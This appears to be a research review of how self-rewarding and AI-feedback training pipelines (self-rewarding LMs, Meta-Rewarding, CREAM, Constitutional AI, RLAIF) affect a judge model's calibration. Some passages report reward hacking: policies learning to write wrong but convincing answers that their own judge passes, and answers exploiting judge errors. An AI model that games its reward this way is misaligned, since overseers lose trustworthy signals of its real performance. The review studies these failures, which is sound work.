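With $\beta = 1$, training squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so the more likely answer's new probability is 0.36/0.52 = 0.69. If each new model becomes the starting point for the next round, that probability rises to 0.84 after the second round and 0.96 after the third, whether or not the answer is correct.

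Squaring the probabilities doubles the log-odds between two answers, so a temperature of 2 would undo one round and a temperature of 8 would undo three. In this ideal case, sharpening makes the model overconfident but keeps the differences between its strong and weak preferences, while training on hard labels gradually erases those differences.

Huang and colleagues accept that self-training can't create information the model lacks, but argue that it can make existing information easier to use. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard. A developer can sample many answers, keep the most probable one, and train the model to produce it directly.

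Under certain assumptions, this kind of self-training provably produces a model that gives nearly all its probability to the starting model's most probable answer, on nearly all prompts. The first assumption is coverage, meaning that the starting model must produce that answer often enough for sampling to find it. If the answer's probability is 1 in 100 on every prompt, the method needs roughly ten times as many samples as it would at 1 in 10. The second is realizability, meaning that the kind of model being trained can represent the sharpened distribution. The DPO version also needs the top answer to be clearly more probable than its rivals, because near-ties are hard to separate.

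None of these assumptions concerns whether the most probable answer is right, which Huang and colleagues tested separately on real models. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. On every dataset, for at least one of the models they tried, this was more accurate than the model's greedy output, which takes the most probable token at each step. Training Phi3.5-Mini on the selected answers then raised its accuracy relative to greedy output by 19% on the MATH dataset, 12% on logic puzzles, and 2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Mistral-7B improved by 9% on MATH, with a wide margin of error.

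These gains are probably overestimates, because the training runs used only models and tasks that had already looked promising, and the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. In other cases, drawing more answers made accuracy worse, sometimes because the starting model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide, and sometimes because the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. The experiments measured accuracy and likelihood, not calibration.

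Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to many rounds, using each new model's log-probabilities as the next reward. They show that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A poor model here is one that is unsure, as measured by the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's top answer. This average is 2 if p is always 0.5 and 100 if p is always 0.01.

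Fu and colleagues' guarantee bounds how often the final model assigns its top answer a probability below some high threshold, such as 0.9. A model that was certain of a wrong answer to every prompt would satisfy it. The result therefore concerns confidence and internal consistency, although Fu and colleagues describe it as better performance. The proof also assumes that the top answer's probability never falls below a fixed minimum in any round, so it assumes some of the stability it is meant to explain.

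Rewarding agreement between samples has a similar effect. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study training in which a model samples several solutions to a problem and is rewarded for those that reach the most common answer. Each round, if run to completion, would multiply the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.60 would rise to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 after one, two and three rounds. He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1, even if the answer is wrong, as long as the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely.

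Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using the average log-probability of its output as the reward. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

Sharpening can also spread between problems. Training the model on problems where the best-rewarded solution was mostly wrong still changed its answers to two unseen problems from wrong to right. But training directly on those two problems had also corrected its answers, so the model already leaned towards the right solutions. The test therefore doesn't show that this spread usually helps.

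### When a label can beat the first guess

Self-training can improve accuracy if the label is better than the model's quick judgment. In the slope formula, $p$ then differs from $\sigma(m)$ in a useful direction. For example, a judge might write out its reasoning before deciding, and the loop could train the model to reach the same verdict without it. The judge might also vote several times, or judge a task where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

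Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right each time it considers a pair, and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. The majority of five votes is then right 68% of the time. For a second judge with a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Vote splits alone don't distinguish the two judges, because both are unanimous on 8.8% of pairs, split 4–1 on 33.6% and split 3–2 on 57.6%. The average majority share is 0.70 for both, which is close to the accuracy of the first judge's majority votes but more than twice that of the second's. When its votes are unanimous, the first judge is right 88% of the time and the second 12%.

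Independent errors are a strong assumption. In the table's example, the model picks one answer in each pair 60% of the time, and that favoured answer is wrong on 40% of the pairs. A single sampled verdict is right 52% of the time, and a majority of five is right 54% of the time. More votes cannot raise accuracy above 60%, because voting only recovers the answer the model already favours.

Even when majority voting improves accuracy, training on the results can damage calibration. Training on the majority verdicts as hard labels can raise accuracy from 60% to 68%, but it still pushes confidence towards 1. An initially calibrated model would end up with an ECE of 0.32. A soft label of 0.68 would keep both the gain in accuracy and the calibration. But the correct value can't be inferred from the votes alone, because they would look the same if the majority were right 32% of the time.

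Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain by checking its own answers. They define the generation–verification gap as

$$\text{gap}(f) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_f)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s answers. The model gives each answer a score $\hat u_f$, and $w$ turns the scores into weights, for example by keeping high-scoring answers and discarding the rest. If 40% of all answers are right and 50% of the answers kept are right, the gap is 10 percentage points.

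Training on the selected answers improves the model only if its answers vary in quality, it scores the better ones higher, and training reproduces the improved selection. The second condition is crucial for a self-judging loop, and a judge can be confident and consistent without meeting it.

Song and colleagues tested several families of models that had not been through preference training, drawing 128 answers to each question. On maths problems, they report that the smallest models gained no accuracy with nearly all the methods of checking, although one of their tables shows a gain of 3.4 points for a Qwen-2 model with half a billion parameters. Medium and large models always gained when they reasoned before scoring an answer, but some gained nothing when they only labelled it correct or incorrect. These results support the idea that extra reasoning can produce a better label, though Song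 and colleagues did not test calibration.

The kind of task also mattered. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen-2, even though the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes much the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model got 9% of its answers right, and checking raised this by 17 points. A sudoku is in principle easier to check than to solve, but this doesn't help a model that can't do the checking, and the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

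One method was a tournament in which the model compared answers in pairs and the winners met in the next round. This is close to how a judge works in a self-judging loop. Each round generally added less accuracy than the one before. Song and colleagues suggest that the answers left in later rounds are more likely to exploit the judge's errors.

Repeated training also stopped producing gains. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training made each answer from the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to be right, but made a large batch of its answers less likely to include a right one. Song and colleagues think the model may fail to recognise rare correct answers and so settle on wrong ones. As the model's answers become more alike, the judge has fewer real differences to choose between, and repeated votes are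 more likely to share the same mistake.

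## What happened to the judge in self-rewarding experiments?

In theory, training on hard labels raises a model's confidence whether or not its verdicts are right. Experiments with self-rewarding models have tested this only indirectly, because researchers usually measured how often the judge agreed with people or with its own earlier verdicts rather than its confidence.

### Agreement with human rankings

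*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The starting examples came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with several human-ranked answers each. The researchers used 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers to teach the model to follow instructions, and 1,630 examples to teach it to judge. Open Assistant has rankings but no written judgments, so an early version of the model wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

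The judging prompt asks for a score out of five for a single answer, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The judge explains its reasoning before it gives the score. Each round of self-judged training then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It scored every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
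4. The highest-scoring answer became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, unless their scores were equal.
5. DPO trained the model on these pairs.

The first of the paper's three iterations is ordinary supervised training on the Open Assistant examples, so the model trained on its own judgments only twice, first on 3,964 pairs and then on 6,942.

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on human rankings held out of training. A model trained only on the instruction examples agreed with the human ordering on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the judging examples, which had been filtered by human rankings, raised agreement by 13.6 points to 78.7%. Two rounds of training on the model's own verdicts raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%, a further gain of 3.0 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these later gains came from better instruction-following in general, since none of the new training pairs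 contained judgments. The test set had only 541 examples, so part of the 3-point gain could be chance.

These figures measure accuracy against human rankings, not calibration, because they depend only on which answer got the higher score. Suppose the judge had reported 0.80 confidence on every pair when its accuracy was 78.7%, and 0.99 on every pair once its accuracy had risen to 81.7%. Its ECE would have risen from 0.013 to 0.173.

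One result in the paper comes closer to measuring calibration. When the judge gave an answer a perfect 5, people had ranked that answer highest 41.5% of the time before self-judged training, 44.3% after one round and 43.2% after two. Each prompt had 2.85 answers on average, so an answer picked at random would be the best about 35% of the time. A perfect score was therefore weak evidence that an answer was the best one, and training hardly changed that. But a score of 5 isn't a stated probability, and several answers to one prompt can deserve it, so these figures can't be used to calculate an ECE.

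The wording of the judging prompt mattered much more than the self-judged training. The model trained only on instruction examples agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt, but on 26.6% with an older prompt that described each score as a category of quality. With the older prompt, its scores also correlated negatively with the human rankings. Any measure of a judge's calibration would therefore apply only to the model and judging prompt tested.

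The model improved as a policy. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before self-judged training to 20.4% after two rounds. Its answers also became more than twice as long, which Yuan and colleagues say may explain some of the gain. They expected the improvement to level off eventually, and left open whether the policy could learn to exploit the judge's flaws.

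### Inflated scores and order bias

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the judge as well as the policy over four rounds, using a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and decides which is more accurate.

In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most. The meta-judge compared that answer's judgments in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings and trained the model to prefer the top-rated judgment to the bottom-rated one. They did this only in the first two rounds, and trained on answers alone in the last two.

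The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding. The judge's agreement with human rankings did not follow the same trend.

| Self-judged rounds completed | Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Self-rewarding, Llama-3-8B | Meta-Rewarding, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
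| 2 | 81.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | – | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | – | 61.5% | 63.0% |

After four rounds, the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with people about as often as it had at the start. Wu and colleagues think this is because the model trained on its own answers, which had become less like the human-written answers in the test.

"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference for testing the judge on model-written answers. Each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. Agreement rose from 61.7% to 64.5% with Meta-Rewarding, but ordinary self-rewarding reached 64.4% without any judge training. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first, the final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with it 57.4% of the time, against 56.0% for the original Llama model. These results suggest at most a slight improvement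 in judging.

The judge's scores changed much more. After two rounds of judge training, the average score for a fixed set of answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, a rise that better answers can't explain.

The meta-judge probably caused it. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Both judgments were of the same answer, so a higher score was no reason to think a judgment was more accurate. If the lower score is more accurate half the time, a meta-judge that nearly always picks the higher one is right only about half the time. When the two scores were equal, its reported preference for the first judgment also grew, from 48% to 88%, even though the researchers had shown it both orders and weighted the results to offset the bias.

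Inflated scores don't by themselves make a judge overconfident in its comparisons, because adding 0.6 to every score would leave every verdict the same. But scores can't go above 5, so inflation pushes the scores of good answers closer together, and Wu and colleagues report that the judge became worse at telling answers apart. A calibrated judge would become less confident in its verdicts as it got worse at this.

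The 11 judgments per answer would have been enough to measure calibration. Two answers with 11 scores each give 121 pairings, and the share in which answer A scores higher could serve as the judge's confidence in A. Comparing that confidence with human rankings after each round would give an expected calibration error and a Brier score. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report either measure.

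### Softer labels from an earlier model

Wang and colleagues, who developed CREAM, blame overconfident labelling for the decline they saw in smaller models. When two answers are about equally good, the judge still has to pick one, and training treats that choice as certain. The model then learns a difference that may not exist and uses it to label the next round's answers.

The experiments used implicit reward to judge answers because models with about 7 billion parameters judged poorly when prompted to score them. With prompted scores, Llama-3's average accuracy on five question sets fell from 80.24% to 77.17% over two rounds. With implicit reward, it ended at 80.71%.

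CREAM uses the model from the previous round as a second judge. Both models rank the same five answers to each prompt, which gives ten pairs to compare. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If one model ranks the answers A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, A, C, E, D, they agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, so $\tau$ is 0.6. Wang and colleagues convert this into a consistency rate, $C = (\tau + 1)/2$, which is the share of pairs in the same order, here 0.8. They average $C$ over all the prompts in a round and use it to weight two copies of the DPO loss, one with the recorded winner and loser and one with them swapped:

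$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

This is the same as training on a soft label of $C$ for the recorded winner, so confidence no longer rises without limit.

Wang and colleagues arrive at this loss by adding a penalty for overconfidence to ordinary DPO. If $m$ is the model's preference margin for the winner, the penalty is $\lambda[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)]$, which is lowest at a confidence of 0.5. The combined loss gives a weight of $1 + \lambda$ to the recorded order and $\lambda$ to the reversed order. Dividing both by their sum gives a soft label of

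$$\frac{1 + \lambda}{1 + 2\lambda}$$

The label is the usual hard 1 when $\lambda = 0$, falls to 0.75 when $\lambda = 0.5$, and approaches 0.5 as $\lambda$ grows. Giving the ordinary DPO loss a smaller weight would slow training without limiting confidence. When the researchers cut the weight to a quarter, Llama-3 ended at 81.32%, compared with 83.37% with CREAM.

If $C$ falls below 0.5, the loss favours the reversed order and trains the model towards the recorded loser. It isn't clear whether this ever happened, because one table in the paper gives an average $C$ of 0.39 for CREAM's first comparison of two rounds, while another gives 0.73.

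The next table shows the policy's average accuracy on the five question sets. In the "fixed soft label" runs, the researchers tuned $C$ by hand instead of calculating it from the rankings.

| Model and method | Before self-judging | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, plain self-rewarding | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama-2 7B, fixed soft label | 49.35% | 48.22% | 49.95% |
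| Llama-2 7B, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama-3, fixed soft label | 80.24% | 80.89% | 81.29% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |

On Llama-2, a fixed soft label prevented nearly all the damage, so comparing rankings between rounds added little. On Llama-3, the comparison added about 2 points. CREAM also helped a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, which ended at 57.46%, compared with 49.33% under plain self-rewarding.

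The difference grew with more training. After five self-judged rounds, Llama-3 had fallen to 68.59% with plain self-rewarding. CREAM peaked at 83.65% after three rounds and was at 82.73% after five.

CREAM worked worse when each prompt had its own value of $C$ than when all prompts shared one average, with Llama-3 reaching 82.24% after two rounds instead of 83.37%. Separate values should have worked better if CREAM works by identifying doubtful verdicts. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to noise, which is plausible because each prompt supplies only ten comparisons. But a single average gives the near-tie between the plant hanger and the photo display the same label as a pair with an obvious winner, so most of CREAM's benefit probably comes from lowering confidence in every verdict, not from identifying the doubtful ones.

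### High consistency, modest accuracy

For Llama-3, the consistency rate between the last two rounds in the table was 0.46 with plain self-rewarding and 0.92 with CREAM. Unrelated rankings would average 0.5, so the rankings from the two plain self-rewarding rounds agreed no more often than chance. The same answers ranked best and worst in both rounds for 12% of prompts, compared with 59% for CREAM and 5% for random rankings. Zhou and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement between a model's prompted verdicts and its implicit reward.

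CREAM's judge was also more accurate than the plain one, but Wang and colleagues report that accuracy stayed at or below 70%. They measured it on RewardBench and on pairs of the models' own answers with known labels.

This gap could mean that a second judge adds little because it makes mostly the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two successive judges are each right on 70% of pairs and agree on 92%. They must then both be right on 66% of pairs and both wrong on 26%, so when they agree, they are right 72% of the time, barely more often than either judge alone. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 58% of pairs but would be right on 84% of those.

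On these figures, a label of 0.92 would be 22 points too confident, and a hard label 30 points. The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers measured accuracy and consistency on different pairs, and each training pair contains the best and worst of five answers, which should be easier to tell apart. CREAM makes the labels less overconfident, but nothing in the method makes $C$ match the share of verdicts that are right.

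Consistency also depends on how much the judge has changed. A model that learned nothing between rounds would have a consistency rate of 1. Soft labels tend to produce smaller changes than hard ones, so some of CREAM's higher consistency may follow from its design.

A judge from outside the loop is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried an external reward model as the second judge. After one round, Llama-2's average accuracy was 50.2% with the external judge and 48.8% with an earlier version of the same model as the second judge. For Llama-3, the results were nearly the same (81.6% and 81.7%).

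### What the convergence theory covers

The convergence guarantee of Fu and colleagues is also about consistency. It limits how often the final model gives its own top answer a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,s^{\,T-1}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad s = (1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs per round, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\gamma$ measures how far the top answer leads its closest rival. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives its top answer.

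The second term in the numerator shrinks with every round because $s$ is less than 1, so Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor start. But the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore no larger than the first even after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the limit. For example, if $p$ is 0.01 on every prompt and never falls lower, the numerator is 10 + 10 after one round and approaches 10 as the rounds continue. Using four times as many pairs per round would also halve the limit.

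The theory also differs from the experiments in that its reward is an answer's log-probability rather than a score from a judging prompt, and its training loss fits the size of the difference between two rewards rather than just which answer won. The proof therefore doesn't cover hard labels, which Wang and colleagues blame for overconfidence.

### Shrinking differences between answers

Near-ties can become more common as self-rewarding training continues. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini score the winning and losing answers. The gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine because the losing answers improved along with the winning ones.

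If score gaps translated directly into log-odds, a gap of 1.8 would justify a confidence of 0.86, and a gap of 0.2 would justify 0.55. A calibrated judge should therefore become less confident as the answers it compares grow more alike, but hard labels record every verdict as certain.

The team was more concerned that training would stop working. They prove that DPO's gradient vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge, which they describe as a collapse of training. In their experiment, though, the plain method's win rate against GPT-4 Preview kept rising, from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth.

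One remedy is to keep the winning and losing responses further apart. The losing response usually comes from the model before self-judged training, while the winning response can come from a temporary "future" model that has had one extra round of training. Two rounds of this method, using a similar amount of compute, gave a win rate of 29.4%.

Larger differences between answers probably make the judge's verdicts more accurate, so hard labels do less harm. But this changes only the pairs, and the experiment doesn't test how well the judge handles close comparisons.

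### Rising scores without rising accuracy

A judge's verdicts on math problems can be checked against the correct answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used DPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about answers to GSM8K problems, without showing the judge the correct answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

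If we treat a pass as a stated probability of 1 that the answer is right, and a fail as 0, the ECE is at least the gap between the share of answers the judge passed and the share that were right. It was therefore at least 0.51 before training and at least 0.74 afterwards. These figures cover verdicts on single answers, not pairs, and the judge already passed far too many answers before training.

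A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and actual accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from training against the judge's own verdicts, not from DPO in general.

The effect was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge was stricter. Before training, it passed 13% of the model's own wrong answers, while Qwen's judge passed 65%. A policy gets less reward for writing convincing wrong answers if the judge rejects most of them.

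Yuan and colleagues' two self-judged rounds may have been too few to reveal this problem. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model evaluated its own solutions by answering questions about them, and favourable answers earned it rewards. Accuracy improved at first. Much later in training, it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it approved when evaluating them.

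Some later work trains self-assessment directly. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a model adds five scores to each answer and gets a reward for matching an external judge's scores. The paper calls this calibration, but it means agreement with another model, so a model could match the judge perfectly and share all its errors. The paper also warns that if the reward falls only in proportion to the error, a model can get most of it by always predicting a score near the judge's average. Its scores would be about as uninformative as those of a judge that reports the same confidence every time.

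No one appears to have published an ECE or a Brier score for the pairwise verdicts in any of these self-rewarding loops. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang and colleagues found that ECE tended to rise over repeated rounds of self-improvement, but they measured it for confidence in answers, in models that did not train on their own verdicts.

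## How do constitutional and self-critique pipelines handle the judge's uncertainty?

Ordinary self-rewarding training records every verdict as certain. In Constitutional AI, published about a year earlier, Anthropic instead trained on the judge's probabilities and checked whether they were calibrated. In several newer systems, the judge changes along with the policy, and developers have published much less about the judge's confidence.

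### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. They began with an assistant that had learned only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They also wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm, which they call a constitution. The first stage of training has five steps:

1. The helpful assistant answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
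2. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the assistant to criticise its answer in light of it.
3. The assistant rewrites the answer to fix the problems it has named.
4. The second and third steps repeat with new random principles until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model, which has had no preference training, learns to imitate the revisions along with ordinary helpful answers.

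The researchers used about 183,000 of these prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest.

In this stage the model critiques and revises its own answers, but it makes no preference judgments because it never compares a revision with the answer it replaces. It is then trained to imitate every revision, with no way to mark one as doubtful. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, and large models did almost as well when they skipped the critique.

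A separate model trained on human preferences scored the revisions. Its harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while its helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues advise caution in interpreting these scores because their earlier work found that such scores were less calibrated at high values.

### Verdicts recorded as probabilities

Preference judgments enter in the second stage:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
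2. A judge, which the paper calls the feedback model, reads the conversation, one random principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B). One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The researchers take the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) and rescale them to sum to one, which gives a soft label.
4. A preference model, which gives each answer a score, trains on 182,831 of these comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
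5. Reinforcement learning trains the first-stage model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

Bai and colleagues expected the soft labels to be fairly well calibrated because the judge was a pretrained model answering a multiple-choice question, and Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration under those conditions. Bai and colleagues checked this by comparing the 52-billion-parameter judge's confidence with its accuracy on pairs of answers that researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They concluded that the probabilities were "reasonably well-calibrated".

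This paper is one of the few studies of training pipelines that measure the calibration of pairwise verdicts, but its result is rough. It shows a calibration plot without an ECE or a Brier score. The full test set has 438 questions, so ten equal confidence groups would hold about 44 each. In a group with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy could fall anywhere from about 68% to 92% by chance.

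The test pairs also differ from the training pairs. Researchers wrote the test questions so that one answer was better, although they made 217 of them deliberately hard. In training, both answers came from the same model, so near-ties were probably more common. A judge can therefore be calibrated on the test pairs but overconfident on the training pairs.

Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones, and they suspect this was because the soft labels were well calibrated. Their explanation agrees with the theory of hard labels, but they describe the improvement only qualitatively and didn't test whether calibration caused it.

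Choosing principles at random also adds uncertainty that a single probability doesn't capture. Suppose one answer is a stern refusal and the other a gentle one. The judge might give the stern answer a 0.9 probability of being better under a principle about avoiding harm, but only 0.3 under a principle about avoiding accusations. Each pair is judged under one principle, so its label records only one of these probabilities. But the preference model is trained on many similar pairs judged under different principles, and it learns something close to the average, 0.6. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles made the preference model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout.

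### The 40–60% clamp

Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that reasons step by step before it chooses. They used the helpful assistant as this judge instead of a pretrained model because it wrote better reasoning. On the test questions, reasoning made the larger models considerably more accurate.

Bai and colleagues found that the judge's probabilities were poorly calibrated when it reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. The reasoning usually states which answer is better, so when the judge then produces a letter, its probability is close to 0 or 1. The switch to a preference-trained judge may have contributed, since preference training had made Anthropic's earlier models overconfident, but the paper attributes the problem to the reasoning.

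"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes clamping the judge's preference probabilities to 40–60%, so that anything above 0.6 became 0.6 and anything below 0.4 became 0.4. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly, and 40–60% improved them further. Without a clamp, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

The paper gives examples of extreme behaviour, although it attributes them to training for too long and doesn't link them to the missing clamp. Some models became too harsh when answering harmful prompts. Others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies.

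Clamping the judge's probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 preserves its verdict but discards nearly all information about its confidence. Pairs at 0.65 and 0.99 both get a label of 0.6, and only probabilities already within the range stay the same. For a judge whose probabilities are almost always near 0 or 1, clamping in effect gives every winner the same smoothed label.

Another option is to sample the reasoning several times and average the probabilities. If four samples give answer A a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01, the average is 0.79. Bai and colleagues did this with five samples on their test questions, and accuracy rose slightly. Using five samples for the training labels would have required about 914,000 pieces of reasoning instead of 183,000. The average would also measure how consistent the judge is, not how accurate it is.

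A simple calculation shows why the clamp's success is hard to interpret. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of pairs but reports 0.99 confidence on all of them. Suppose also that the preference model reproduces each label exactly, and that reinforcement learning maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty strength is 1 and training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of writing the preferred answer rather than the other one by the label's odds.

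| Label for the preferred answer | Score gap | Change in the policy's odds | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (no clamp) | 4.60 | ×99 | 0.19 | 0.196 |
| 0.80 (20–80% clamp) | 1.39 | ×4 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.60 (40–60% clamp) | 0.41 | ×1.5 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

In this example, the 20–80% clamp gives perfectly calibrated labels. Unclamped labels are overconfident, and labels clamped to 40–60% are underconfident by about the same amount. So the fact that the 40–60% clamp worked best doesn't show that its labels were calibrated.

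The clamp may have helped for either of two reasons. The judge may have been right on only about 60% of the training pairs, which would make 0.6 the correct label. Or the labels may have been too low but helped anyway, because small score gaps reduce the policy's reward for exaggerating whatever the judge prefers. The extreme responses that appeared without the clamp fit the second explanation. The judge's accuracy on the training pairs would help decide between the two, but Bai and colleagues measured accuracy only on the separate test questions.

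The clamp also weakens the judge's most one-sided preferences the most, which a stronger penalty wouldn't do. A preference for a stock phrase that the judge almost always rewards would be one of these. Suppose the judge is certain every time, but its verdicts vary across similar pairs and the preference model learns the average label. If answers with some feature win 60% of the time, the clamp cuts the score gap from 0.41 to 0.08, about a fifth of its size. If they win 99% of the time, the gap falls from 4.60 to 0.40, less than a tenth of its size.

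### One pass with a frozen judge

In Constitutional AI, the judge labels all the pairs before reinforcement learning begins, and a preference model trained on those labels then supplies the reward. The policy can learn the judge's mistakes, but they can't make the judge more confident because it never trains on its own labels. In self-rewarding training, the judge's mistakes can increase its confidence.

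A frozen judge has a different weakness, because the answers it assesses keep changing. Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the training pairs and to start reinforcement learning, so that the policy's answers would resemble those the preference model had seen, but they expected this resemblance to hold mainly in the early phases. Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy towards high scores, where their earlier work had found preference models less calibrated.

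There is some direct evidence that a frozen judge's calibration depends on the problems it sees. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked a judge that scored answers to maths problems one at a time while a policy trained against it. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average confidence was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers as an outside check on the policy. In more than 18,000 comparisons between the trained models, the crowdworkers rated the constitutional models as more harmless than models trained on human labels of harm. Bai and colleagues had told them to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded dodging. These comparisons measure the quality of the policy's answers, so they don't show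 whether the judge's confidence was right.

### Soft labels and answer order

Other developers adopted the same approach, calling it reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), by Lee and colleagues, used a judge's probabilities as soft labels to train a reward model. It averaged these probabilities over both orders of the answers to reduce order bias, as Badshah and colleagues later did.

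Unlike the clamp, averaging lowers the judge's confidence only on pairs where the order of the answers affects it. But it can't detect a mistake that the judge makes in both orders, such as a preference for longer answers.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This average hides the judge's uncertainty, because an answer gets the same reward whether the judge puts all the probability on 5 or splits it equally between 1 and 9. Agnihotri and Kapoor list this version as uncalibrated and note that the correction for answer order applied only to the preference labels.

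*HRLAIF* (2024), which also corrected for answer order, found that the AI's labels agreed well with human preferences on some categories of prompt but were notably deficient on others. This finding is about accuracy rather than calibration, but it suggests that one clamp won't suit every category.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes an AI label as a stand-in for the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. It warns that an overconfident judge can distort the training objective. For example, if people split 60–40 between two answers and the judge gives the more popular one a probability of 0.95, the reward model learns a score gap of 2.94 instead of the 0.41 that the human votes justify.

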